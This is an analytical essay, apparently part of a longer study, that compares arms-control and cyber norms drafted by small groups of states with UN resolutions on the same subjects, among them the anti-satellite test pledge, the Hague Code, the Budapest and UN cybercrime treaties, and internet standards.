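Governments sometimes face almost the same norm twice, once in a document that one state or a small group wrote and once in a UN resolution. Two good examples from arms control are a pledge about missile tests in space and a code of conduct on ballistic missiles. Neither is as well controlled as an experiment, but both involve real decisions by identifiable foreign ministries on known dates.

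### Ten pledges and 155 votes

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies from Earth directly at a satellite, and a destructive test leaves debris that can stay in orbit for decades. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have run such tests. Russia's test in November 2021 created more than 1,800 trackable pieces, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025). In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct any more destructive tests and encouraged other countries to promise the same. Each government makes its own declaration, which has no legal force, and no group of states negotiated a text.

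Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022) reported that by early December 2022 nine countries had joined the United States in pledging not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. On 7 December the General Assembly adopted resolution 77/41, an American-led text calling on all states to make the same commitment. The UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) records 155 states in favour, 9 against, 9 abstaining and 20 not voting.

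That is a gap of 145 states, or 75 per cent of the UN's members. Pledges later rose to 38, according to a November 2024 count in Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023), narrowing the gap to 117 states, or 61 per cent. If the forum explained the whole gap, either figure would be a very large legitimacy discount.

Moving a text to the UN clearly doesn't win over more states. According to the UN General Assembly's committee report, eleven countries submitted the draft resolution on anti-satellite tests, and four of them (Brazil, Liberia, Spain and Ukraine) had not made the pledge themselves. They can hardly have objected to the norm or to its American sponsor. A delegate can vote in a few seconds, but a national pledge needs someone in the capital to propose it, clear it with the defence ministry and announce it. Foye and Hernández (2022) point out in *UN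 First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* that most countries cannot conduct such a test. Few officials would therefore think a pledge worth the trouble.

Two years after the Assembly asked every state to make the pledge, at least 117 of the 155 states had still not made it, even though governments could no longer say they were waiting for a universal body to ask.

Of the 28 countries that made the pledge after the vote, 25 belong to the European Union, whose 27 members committed jointly, as European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems* reported. The UN may have helped a little even within the EU. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Lithuania commits not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests* begins by citing the resolution, although Lithuania had co-sponsored it and needed little persuading. The UN's request raised support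 for the pledge by about 15 percentage points if it prompted all 28 new pledges, but by less than 2 points if it prompted only the three from outside the EU.

These figures could be too low, since some governments may think they already committed themselves by voting yes. But the resolution only asks states to make a commitment, so a state that only voted for it could test a missile without breaking a promise of its own.

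Moving the pledge to the UN did not win over any of the four countries that have run anti-satellite missile tests. The United States had already made the pledge, Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. The stated objections were mostly about the resolution's content. Foye and Hernández report that the eight opponents in the Assembly's disarmament committee, including Russia and China, noted that the United States already had such missiles, so a halt to testing would do little to prevent an arms race in space. Pakistan, which abstained, called the draft "piecemeal".

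The opponents were right that the pledge is narrow. The Secure World Foundation notes that it does not stop a country from developing these missiles or using them in a war. US support for the pledge is also insecure. In June 2025 an American delegate still called on all states to refrain from destructive tests, in a statement to a UN committee (*U.S. Statement*, 2025). But the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, from October 2026, points out that any administration can drop the pledge, and that it was missing from seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space that Washington had put to a UN working group in July.

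A similar Russian pledge helps to show whether American sponsorship was the problem. In October 2004 Russia promised not to be the first to place weapons in outer space. Ten years later the General Assembly encouraged all states to consider making the same commitment, by 126 votes to 4 with 46 abstentions. The Secure World Foundation found that only 37 countries had made it by October 2025. Almost the same number of states have therefore joined the Russian pledge as the American one, though large majorities supported both at the UN. This can be explained by how little a vote commits a state to, but not by dislike of the United States.

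### The Hague Code of Conduct

The gap is much smaller in the second pair. The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation asks states to restrain their development of ballistic missiles, report on their missile policies every year and tell one another before they launch. The Code is not a treaty, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that it has no way to verify what subscribers declare.

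Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports, wrote the first draft of the Hague Code of Conduct and then opened the discussion to others. In November 2002, 93 states subscribed at a conference in The Hague, according to *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)*. Dawn's *Missile code of conduct signed* (2002) reported that several countries that were developing missiles stayed away. China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan were not among the 93. The Code had 128 subscribers by February 2008 and 143 by July 2021, according to NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* for the 2021 figure.

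The General Assembly has passed resolutions supporting the Code since 2004. The first drew roughly 160 votes in favour, and one in December 2018 drew roughly 170. The Code had 140 subscribers at the end of 2019, based on the log in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Jordan takes the Chairmanship of the Code* (2026). The 2018 resolution therefore had about 30 more supporters than the Code had subscribers, a gap equal to 16 per cent of the UN's members. The gap could not have been very large, because even a unanimous vote would have exceeded the number of subscribers by only about 50.

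| Norm | States that committed themselves | Votes for it in the General Assembly | Gap in states | Gap as a share of UN members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No destructive anti-satellite missile tests | 10 (December 2022) | 155 (December 2022) | 145 | 75% |
| The same, two years later | 38 (November 2024) | 155 (December 2022) | 117 | 61% |
| No first placement of weapons in space | 37 (October 2025) | 126 (December 2014) | 89 | 46% |
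| Hague Code of Conduct | 140 (end of 2019) | About 170 (December 2018) | About 30 | About 16% |

Part of the 16 per cent must come from the extra work of subscribing, since even a country with no missiles and little to report has to file a report every year. The forum can account for only the rest, perhaps a few percentage points. But some of the 50 states that subscribed after 2002 may have done so because the Assembly had recommended the Code. In that case, the club's text would have won fewer subscribers on its own, and the true discount would be larger.

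This gap is much smaller than the one for anti-satellite tests because the Code has an organisation that keeps asking states to join. The Code also started in a club, and promising to follow it is, if anything, more work. Subscribers meet every year, and Austria runs a contact point for them in Vienna. States from outside the original club help to run the Code. The chair passed from Uruguay to Jordan at the May 2026 meeting, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting* (2026). The anti-satellite pledge has no common document to sign and no annual meeting. I expect the gap for that pledge would shrink if someone supplied both, whatever the forum.

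The UN supports the Code. Its disarmament chief told the same meeting that the Code "remains a unique and important tool" (Nakamitsu 2026, *Annual meeting of subscribing States to the Hague Code of Conduct*).

The Code has the same weakness as the anti-satellite pledge, in that both are popular mainly among countries that would never have broken them. SIPRI counted at least 27 states with ballistic missiles in 2022, so well over 100 of the Code's subscribers have none to restrain.

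### How the EU's space code failed in New York

The European Union's code of conduct for outer space is the clearest case of a text that failed because of its forum, or at least one whose opponents blamed the forum. The EU proposed it in September 2007 in reply to a General Assembly resolution asking for ideas. In December 2008, EU governments backed a first draft as a basis for talks with the main spacefaring countries. They hoped for a text "acceptable to the greatest number of states", according to a later EU decision.

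The EU consulted more widely only after that. It held three open meetings, in Kiev and Bangkok in 2013 and in Luxembourg in May 2014, and more than 80 states took part in at least one, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The consultation process for the international code of conduct*. But the EU kept control of the draft. A 2015 commentary in SpaceNews explained that many countries wanted to negotiate it rather than offer views for the EU to accept or ignore, though it also credited the EU with adopting most of the suggestions it received. At the last meeting, the chairman, Jacek Bylica, admitted that the draft did not meet "the concerns and expectations of all", according to Farnsworth's *Fate of Space Code Remains Unclear*.

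In July 2014 the leaders of the five BRICS countries called for "inclusive and consensus-based multilateral negotiation" within the UN, "without specific deadlines". Arms Control Today's *EU Ready for Negotiations on Space Code* reported that the United States and EU members had resisted this because they expected to get stuck on procedure. Both positions were partly about power, because in talks that require consensus and have no deadline, any participant can stop a text it dislikes by waiting.

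As a compromise, the EU then invited every state to negotiate at UN headquarters in New York from 27 to 31 July 2015, with help from the UN's disarmament office but without a mandate from the General Assembly. Delegations from 109 states came. They changed the work programme at the start of the week, according to the chair's summary (Marchisio 2015, *Multilateral Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities*). Arms Control Wonk's *Space Code of Conduct Mugged in New York* (2015) names Russia and China as the "ringleaders" of the opposition, with support from the other three BRICS countries and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states. By the end of the week the EU had conceded that any negotiations should take place within the UN "through a mandate of the General Assembly".

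This objection was also about the mandate, but it was the reverse of the American one. The critics were taking part in talks held in the UN building, but they objected that the General Assembly had no authority over those talks.

Some delegations also objected to the draft's content. Some feared that its reference to self-defence would help justify attacks on satellites. Others disliked that it combined civil and military activities, which the UN handles in separate bodies. Russia and China also had a competing draft treaty against placing weapons in space, which the BRICS leaders had welcomed in the same 2014 statement that asked for UN talks on the code.

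Farnsworth reported in *No End in Sight for Space Code* that after the meeting, officials from several key countries had no timetable for finishing the code. In January 2016 an American official called the process "unsuccessful", according to Arms Control Today's *Space Code Process Called ‘Unsuccessful’* (2016). Nobody took the EU's text through the Assembly, so we can't know how many of its critics would have accepted it there.

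Like the code, the 2022 anti-satellite resolution was a non-binding rule about behaviour in space with Western backing, but it was adopted by the Assembly itself. The five BRICS countries, which had spoken together about the code, split over the resolution. Brazil co-sponsored it and South Africa voted for it, India abstained, and Russia and China voted no. Brazil and South Africa acted as states would if their objection to the forum had been sincere, while Russia and China acted as sceptics would predict. However, the resolution was far narrower than the code and seven years had passed, so the votes are weak evidence about any one country.

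Russia's conduct inside the UN strengthens the sceptics' case. A General Assembly working group on reducing threats in space ended in 2023 without consensus. A broader one first met in April 2025, but that session never got beyond procedure. Many states wanted to start on the substance, but Russia reportedly kept raising procedural objections (Raju, 2026, *Space security governance*). By then Russia had both the universal body and the mandate that the EU's critics had asked for.

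The other major powers also seem to look first at the text and its sponsor. In 2024 China abstained on a resolution, co-sponsored by the United Kingdom, that restated the existing ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Raju and Su (2026), in *Seeking Stability in Outer Space*, find this notable, because a nuclear explosion in space would badly damage China's own satellites, and China gave no reason for abstaining. In 2025 the United States and Israel cast the only votes against the Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. Raju reports that the United States explained its vote by citing the resolution's mention of the Russian and Chinese draft treaty.

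### A treaty that did without the UN

The Mine Ban Treaty won the support of many states without a UN mandate. In the mid-1990s, UN-sponsored talks on landmines produced new restrictions but no ban, and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where arms control treaties usually begin, could act only by consensus. In October 1996, Canada invited any government that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa and sign one the following year. Negotiators finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December.

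The Mine Ban Treaty had 165 members in early 2025, according to Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. That is ten more than voted for the anti-satellite resolution, and joining a treaty demands far more of a state than voting for a resolution. Members have destroyed over 53 million mines, according to a 2026 release from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. In this case, a norm made outside the UN system did better on both endorsement and uptake than most norms made inside it.

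Supporters of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty did several things that the EU did not do for its space code of conduct. They opened the talks to any state that accepted the aim of a ban, and those states could change the text in Oslo, by a vote if necessary. When the United States asked for exceptions, the conference refused. Small countries could see from this that a large one had not written the rules for them. Austria, Norway, South Africa and other small and middle-sized states led the work alongside Canada. An international campaign of civil society groups, which won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, pushed governments to join.

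The rule was also easy to understand. It bans all anti-personnel mines and no other weapons, so a ministry with two arms control experts could work out what it would have to do. Countries with mined land could expect help with clearing it and caring for victims. The treaty proves that most states can accept a text negotiated outside the UN. But the simple rule and the expected help would have made the text more attractive whoever wrote it, so we can't tell how much of the treaty's success came from the open talks.

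The mine ban's supporters could also go ahead without its opponents. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, but a minefield that Mozambique clears is safe whether or not Russia signs. The EU's space code, by contrast, needed Russia and China to take part, because debris from an anti-satellite test by either country threatens everyone's satellites. Rules on training frontier AI are more like the space code in this respect.

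Leaving Russia outside the Mine Ban Treaty eventually led other states to withdraw. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 (Euromaidan Press, *Ban lifted*, 2026), and Poland's exit was due to take effect on 20 February (Brussels Signal, 2025). Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Unless other states have joined since, the five departures leave about 160 members. Ukraine's president also signed a withdrawal law in July 2025, but the treaty does not let a state's withdrawal take effect while that state is at war.

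All five countries border Russia, and they gave its invasion of Ukraine as their reason for leaving. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argued that withdrawal would needlessly endanger civilians. Neither argument concerned where diplomats negotiated the treaty. These governments had come to see keeping the ban as a greater security risk, and the treaty's 28 years of legitimacy did not outweigh that. A treaty from a consensus forum might have bound Russia too, but Russia could have used its veto there to prevent a ban altogether.

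### A club that kept growing

The Proliferation Security Initiative had a much less open start. President George W. Bush launched it in May 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and their parts, mostly at sea. The initiative is not based on a treaty. The United States and ten partners, eight of them European, wrote its Statement of Interdiction Principles that year, and any state can join by endorsing it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*.

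By November 2024 the initiative had at least 111 endorsing states, ten times the number that drafted its principles. Russia now complains about narrow circles, but it joined in 2004, when its relations with Washington were better. Members recruited the latest endorsers directly, without reopening the text. According to NTI, they met 22 African countries that had not yet endorsed the principles, and five of them (Benin, Equatorial Guinea, Ghana, Togo and Zambia) then did.

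Other states still question whether the initiative is legal, particularly the stopping of ships on the high seas. China, Pakistan and South Africa have stayed out, and India has attended exercises without joining, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*. A UN text could address legal concerns in a way that a club's text can't, because a Security Council resolution can create legal authority. The United States wanted resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, to authorise interdictions explicitly, but the provision was dropped from the draft after some Council members objected, as the Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative* recounts. More than 100 governments have endorsed interdiction as a voluntary principle, though the Council would not accept it as a binding rule.

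## Internet governance: do states left out of the drafting stay out

Endorsing voluntary principles, as more than 100 governments did with the Proliferation Security Initiative, commits a state to little. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is a binding treaty that requires each party to outlaw acts such as breaking into computers, to give its police powers to search and preserve data, and to help other parties' investigators. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the European Union and now has 46 members, opened it for signature in November 2001. Its members wrote the treaty with four invited countries: the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, *From Budapest to Hanoi*, 2025). If exclusion from drafting has lasting effects, most other countries should still be outside the treaty 25 years later.

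### Who joined the Budapest Convention

The Convention on Cybercrime had 84 parties by October 2026. The table's periods come from the Council of Europe's *Milestones*, and its accessions come from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime*. "Outsiders" are states that neither belong to the Council of Europe nor took part in the negotiations.

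| Period | New parties | Outsiders among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 11 | 0 |
| 2006–2010 | 19 | 0 |
| 2011–2015 | 17 | 5 |
| 2016–2021 | 19 | 13 |
| 2022–October 2026 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 84 | 36 |

No state left out of the drafting joined in the first nine years, but every new party since 2022 has been one. The slow start is weak evidence that these states resented being left out. States that helped draft the treaty were slow too, because changing the law on police searches takes years regardless of who wrote the treaty. Britain and Japan joined after 2010, Sweden joined only in 2021, and Ireland still hasn't ratified.

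States left out of the drafting also have a harder time joining. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo explain that the Council of Europe first reviews the applicant's criminal law and human rights safeguards. Every existing party must then consent, and the Council's Committee of Ministers must approve by a two-thirds majority. A country that has not joined may have refused, but it may also have failed the review or never asked. Thirteen states held invitations in June 2026, including Kenya, Mexico and South Korea. Two of them, Kazakhstan and Seychelles, have since joined.

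States that join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime late gain some influence over how it develops. The committee of member states issues guidance on interpreting the treaty, and it drafted a second protocol, on electronic evidence, which opened for signature in 2022. Chile, Colombia and Morocco had no part in drafting the original treaty but were among the 22 states that signed the protocol on the first day. Latecomers can't rewrite the treaty, but their influence over later work partly answers the concern that they can only accept rules written by others.

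### Russia and South Africa had a seat

Some governments in the global South have called the treaty "in name and spirit a European convention" and dismissed it as unrepresentative, according to Propp and Kennedy-Mayo. Russia encouraged this view. Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime* reports that Russia described the treaty as "too European" ever to become universal and set out to replace it.

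But Russia belonged to the Council of Europe from 1996 to 2022, including throughout the negotiations, so it could hardly say that others had written the treaty without it. Its more specific objection was to Article 32(b), which lets police obtain data stored in another country without that government's permission if someone with the legal right to disclose the data agrees. In 2005 President Vladimir Putin authorised Russia's signature with a statement about that article, and in 2008 he withdrew the authorisation. This looks much more like an objection to the treaty's content than to the forum.

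South Africa also took part in the drafting and signed in 2001, but it never ratified, citing concerns about sovereignty. Taking part was therefore not enough to bring in either country, and the 36 outside states joined without having done so.

### India's objection

India is the best example of a state that stayed out of an agreement because of the forum that drafted it. According to EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project on cyber diplomacy, India has brought its law largely into line with the Budapest Convention on cybercrime but regards the treaty as discriminatory because others drafted it without India. RUSI's *Why Haven't India and Indonesia Signed Up For Anti-Spyware Dialogue?* notes that India has long been reluctant to sign agreements it had no say in negotiating, and gives the Paris Call, a French-led declaration on cyberspace, as another case.

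India also objects to the treaty's content. According to EU Cyber Direct, the country shares Russia's concern about Article 32(b), and some Indian critics think the rules on mutual legal assistance do not commit other states firmly enough to cooperate. These critics would prefer a process run by the UN.

India's later behaviour allows a rough test. The UN adopted its own cybercrime treaty in 2024, and India signed it on 25 September 2026. India's foreign minister said the treaty would strengthen international cooperation for a safer digital future, according to Business Standard's *Jaishankar signs UN cybercrime convention, meets Russia's Lavrov at UNGA* (2026). The UN text borrows heavily from Budapest, so India has now signed at the UN much of what it refused when a smaller group of states had drafted it. It signed even though the other negotiators had rejected a long list of extra offences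 that India, Russia, China and Iran had wanted.

India's case does not isolate the effect of the forum, because the UN treaty has no equivalent of Article 32(b). The treaty therefore removed one of India's objections to the content as well as its objection to the forum. India has also signed but so far not ratified the treaty, so the treaty's main rules do not bind it. Still, India is probably the closest real case to State B in the earlier model, which refuses a club's text but accepts one from the UN.

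### Why Brazil joined after objecting for years

Brazil made the same complaint as India. According to EU Cyber Direct, it called the treaty Western-biased and not inclusive because it had not taken part in the drafting, and it supported Russia's calls for a replacement in BRICS meetings. But in December 2019, Brazil accepted an invitation to join and began the process. It acceded on 30 November 2022, according to the Council of Europe's *Notification of Accession* (2022).

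Brazil joined because it had come to want the treaty's benefits more, not because anyone had reopened the text for it. Platonow (2022), in *Brazil joins Budapest convention against cybercrime*, stressed fast access to evidence produced abroad. When a Brazilian bank loses money to fraudsters who use a foreign email service, the police need the account records before the company deletes them. Parties to the treaty run a network of contact points that answer such requests at any hour. CyberBRICS, in *Brazil joins the Convention on Cybercrime*, written when Brazil's senate approved the treaty, also expected technical help and better tools for prosecutors, but warned that joining a "Europe-led" model could complicate Brazil's position in BRICS.

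Jair Bolsonaro, who became president in January 2019, was much closer to Washington than his predecessors, so the treaty's Western sponsors may have become a point in its favor. In the earlier model's terms, both v, the value Brazil saw in the text, and s, its relation to the sponsors, may have risen while L, the legitimacy of the forum, stayed low. Brazil's objection could have been sincere throughout but been outweighed once the country needed foreign evidence.

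Brazil's example shows that a practical benefit only members get can outweigh a state's objection to the forum. It doesn't show that every outsider will give in, since India could make the same calculation and has not.

### Copying the treaty without joining it

The Budapest Convention has influenced states that never joined it. By December 2025, 134 states had updated their criminal law in line with it, up from 70 in 2013, according to the Council of Europe. The treaty had 81 parties at the time, so at least 53 other states had adopted the substance of rules they had not formally accepted. According to the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding*, over 164 countries have used the treaty as a guideline or model law.

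The Council of Europe is measuring its own influence here, and some of these states might have passed similar laws anyway, since most countries want to punish hacking. The Council's training programmes probably account for part of the spread. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* reports that 186 states have taken part in the Council's cybercrime activities. Still, the number of states that adopted similar laws without joining the treaty is too large to dismiss, and it includes India and South Africa. South Africa never ratified the treaty but included many of its elements in a new Cybercrimes Act.

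A state can use a treaty's rules without endorsing the treaty. A justice ministry that needs a law against hacking will look for a tested model, and it can copy one without making any public statement about who wrote it, which a foreign minister cannot avoid when signing the same text. Someone who looked only at signatures would therefore have wrongly concluded that India rejects the Budapest rules.

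### The UN's rival treaty

In October 2017 Russia sent UN members a draft convention of its own. Two years later the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiating a UN treaty, with the United States and European countries against and Brazil abstaining. Western governments thought that a good treaty already existed and that states should join it. They also failed to block the Algerian diplomat whom Russia and its partners had proposed as chair, although Propp and Kennedy-Mayo judged that she proved fair-minded.

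Negotiations began in 2022. The Western states took part despite having voted against holding them, and they won most of the arguments. Russia had asked for a treaty that covered extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities" (Meduza, *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*), but the result mainly covers hacking, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. In the last session Iran, with Russia's support, forced seven rounds of voting to try to defeat human rights safeguards, but only about twenty states voted with it each time. The General Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus on 24 December 2024.

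Just Security argues that Russia's effort to replace the Budapest Convention backfired, because the parties to the older treaty used it as the starting point for the new one. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* also finds that the UN text largely mirrors the Budapest definitions. Countries that had no say in 2001 did get one in 2022, but by then over a hundred states had written their laws around the earlier text, which gave its parties an advantage that a General Assembly vote could not remove.

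The two texts still differ. The UN treaty lets states collect and share electronic evidence for any crime that carries a sentence of four years or more, whether or not a computer was involved. It also includes a clause against using the treaty to suppress free expression, which earlier UN crime treaties lack.

### Signatures and ratifications

Seventy-one states and the European Union signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025, according to the United Nations. Observers had expected about 30. Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that the treaty had 96 signatories by 4 December 2026.

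The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* names 94 states and the EU as signatories in October 2026. Comparing that list with the parties to the Budapest Convention gives the following:

| | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Signed the UN treaty and joined Budapest | 44 |
| Signed the UN treaty only | 50 |
| Joined Budapest only | 40 |

The 50 include China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The forum does not explain why all of them are outside Budapest, since most were never invited and some, like Russia, disliked the content. Among the 44, Western objections to the forum did not last either, once the text had turned out acceptable and staying out meant less influence over it. Many governments that voted against even starting the negotiations have signed the resulting convention. Eighteen of the EU's 27 members have signed, and the European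 Parliament approved the EU's own membership by 497 votes to 91, with 46 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

In 13 months, only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the treaty, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect. That is no slower than the Budapest Convention, which had only two ratifications after the same time, from Albania and Croatia. The Budapest Convention could take effect sooner because it needed just five.

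Those three ratifications also came with exceptions. All three states refused to be bound by the clause that lets another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also excluded three of the treaty's eleven offences, the ones covering child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It said these articles contradicted sharia, its own laws and its social values. Even when a treaty is made in a body where every state has a seat, a government can accept the treaty and reject some of its most widely supported rules.

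### Who objects to the UN treaty

The United States attended the signing ceremony in Hanoi but did not sign, and told The Record only that it "continues to review the treaty". Japan, New Zealand and Israel also took part in the talks but have not signed. Just Security reports that Ukraine stayed out of the negotiations for political reasons and that many observers saw the treaty as a Russian Trojan horse. Ukraine was clearly objecting to the treaty's sponsorship by Russia, its rival.

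The loudest critics are outside government. A dozen human rights organisations asked states not to sign, and most technology companies stayed away from Hanoi. They fear that governments will present the pursuit of dissidents or security researchers as ordinary police work and demand data about them. They object mainly to the treaty's content, but also to the forum. Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* argues that the treaty put state security before human rights from the outset. These critics want civil society and companies to have a say alongside governments, so a forum open to all states can still seem closed to them.

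That dispute continues. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on rules for civil society's participation in the body that will oversee the treaty, as Anjum and Abdalla (2026) explain in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*. The disagreements include how long observers may keep their accreditation and whether they may refer to the situation in particular countries.

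Moving the subject to the UN won Russia's signature, but Russia too is dissatisfied with what the treaty says. It plans to ratify with reservations, and in June 2026 it proposed a supplementary protocol that would add offences such as extremism, public disorder and the criminal use of AI. In August, China proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have asked for evidence that existing law leaves a gap before anyone adds to the treaty. Governments are due to discuss a protocol in January 2027.

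### How eleven norms by twenty experts became everyone's

Rules on how states themselves should behave in cyberspace have spread more easily from a small group to all UN members. They came from a UN Group of Governmental Experts, a type of committee in which a limited number of states each send one expert and every member must agree to the report. In 2015, one such group, with experts from 20 countries, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Among other things, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure, knowingly let attackers operate from their territory, or attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. They should also help other states respond to attacks when asked, and report software vulnerabilities responsibly.

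It took about a decade to turn this into a text with a permanent home:

1. *Endorsement by the Assembly.* In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. It did so without a vote and without reopening the text.
2. *A split.* The next group of experts failed to agree in 2017, mostly over how international law applies to cyber operations. In 2018 Russia proposed a working group open to every state, and the United States proposed another group of experts. The Assembly approved both, Russia's by 119 votes to 46 and the American one by 138 to 12.
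3. *Review by all states.* The open group reaffirmed the norms by consensus in March 2021. Some states had proposed new ones, and the chair recorded these in a separate summary instead of reopening the eleven.
4. *Guidance from the experts.* Two months later the smaller group, now with 25 countries, agreed on advice for putting each norm into practice. BRICS leaders praised its report that year, as CyberBRICS notes.
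5. *A merger.* In December 2021 Russia and the United States jointly sponsored a resolution that welcomed both reports, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.
6. *A permanent body.* A second open group finished in July 2025 with an agreement to create a standing UN mechanism. It first met from 20 to 24 July 2026, according to Tao and Sun (2026), in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*.

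The United States and Russia disagreed over whether a small group or an open one should continue the work, but the 2018 votes suggest that many governments were willing to accept either. The two resolutions received 257 yes votes in total in an Assembly of 193 states, so at least 64 states, a third of the members, must have voted for both.

The EU's space code failed in New York in the same year that the experts agreed on their norms. Both texts were voluntary, and both began with a few countries. But the 20 experts came from countries including the United States, Russia, China, Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Malaysia and Pakistan, so a government that distrusted one of these countries could usually find another it trusted. The group also had the Assembly's mandate from the beginning, while the EU sought one too late. By the time all states had their own forum, the Assembly had already told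 them to follow the text, and the most likely opponents had helped to write it.

The open group mattered, even though it did not change the norms' wording, because every state could object and propose additions. After that, a government could no longer say that others had imposed the norms on it. This suggests a later review can partly make up for exclusion from the first draft, at least where the rules are voluntary and the main rivals already agree.

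Every state endorsed the norms, but not all have complied with them. On 23 December 2015, the day the Assembly asked states to follow the norms, hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack. An expert from Russia had agreed to the norm on critical infrastructure only months before the attack. Just Security also describes intrusions into essential American infrastructure by groups linked to the Chinese state. The norms give victims an agreed standard to cite when they accuse an attacker, but no one can enforce them.

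States kept arguing over new rules even after they reached agreement. In a paper submitted to the July 2026 meeting, China asked for cyberspace rules to be kept up to date and for a global system to test how much cybersecurity risk large AI models pose.

### Standards that no government signed

Engineers and a private corporation wrote the rules that the internet runs on. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the protocols that computers use to exchange data. It has no formal membership, so anyone can join its discussions, and it decides by "rough consensus" instead of voting. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates domain names and the numerical addresses behind them, so that a given name leads to the same place everywhere. Governments can advise ICANN, but they don't run it.

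Many of the states that had no part in setting up ICANN objected to its role at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. ICANN worked under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which gave one government a special role in the domain name system that all countries used. Brazil, China, Iran and others wanted an intergovernmental body to take over, but the United States refused. In a compromise reached in Tunis, governments declared that they should all have an equal role in internet governance and created a yearly forum to discuss it. The forum could not make decisions, and ICANN continued to work under its US contract.

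The dispute returned in December 2012, when members of the International Telecommunication Union met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telephone and data traffic. Russia and several Arab states proposed giving governments authority over internet names and addresses, but withdrew the proposal. The final package included a non-binding resolution on the internet. It also included treaty language on spam and network security that critics thought could justify controls on content. Of the 144 states entitled to sign, 89 did, including Brazil, China, Russia and South Africa. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, most of Europe, Japan, India and Kenya.

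Of the 144 states present, 62 per cent signed the text produced by a universal body, but all of them kept using the IETF's protocols, which no state had signed. Russia and China never switched to another system, although they had spent a decade objecting to the people who maintained the existing one.

The governments' protests helped change who supervised ICANN. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made Washington's special role harder to defend, and the US government gave up its contract with ICANN in October 2016. Use of the standards, already nearly universal, stayed the same.

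### Why states use what they reject

A protocol is useful only if the computer at the other end follows it too. A country that adopted its own would lose contact with everyone who hadn't. Suppose that connection to the whole world is worth b to a state, and that it would gain a in control by moving to a rival network. If s is the share of the world's users on the rival network, including its own, then leaving pays only when

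a > b(1 − s)

If b = 10 and a = 3, a country with 2 per cent of the world's users that leaves alone gives up 9.8 to gain 3. China, with roughly 20 per cent, would give up 8. Leaving is worthwhile only for a group with over 70 per cent of all users, and its members would have to leave together. The IETF's legitimacy does not appear in the formula, so a government can think the forum wholly illegitimate and still have no good reason to leave.

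Nobody has to inspect networks for compliance, because a network that breaks the protocol cuts itself off. By contrast, a state that violates the eleven norms by attacking a power grid may gain from it and can deny responsibility.

Technical dependence makes states use a protocol, but it doesn't make them accept its designers' ideas. China and Russia have stayed connected to the global internet while taking much of the control they were asking for. China runs the standard protocols but blocks foreign websites at its borders. Russia passed a law in 2019 so that its part of the internet could work alone in an emergency.

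Dependence leads networks to adopt only the standards they can't do without. In 1998 the IETF published IPv6, a new version of the internet's addressing system, because the old addresses were running out. A network that ignored IPv6 could still reach almost everything, so its owners had little reason to pay for the change. More than 25 years later, only about half of Google's users connect through it. The older version came out of a US Defense Department programme in 1981, while IPv6 came from a forum that anyone can join. The forum's legitimacy therefore can't explain why the older version spread everywhere and the newer one has spread slowly.

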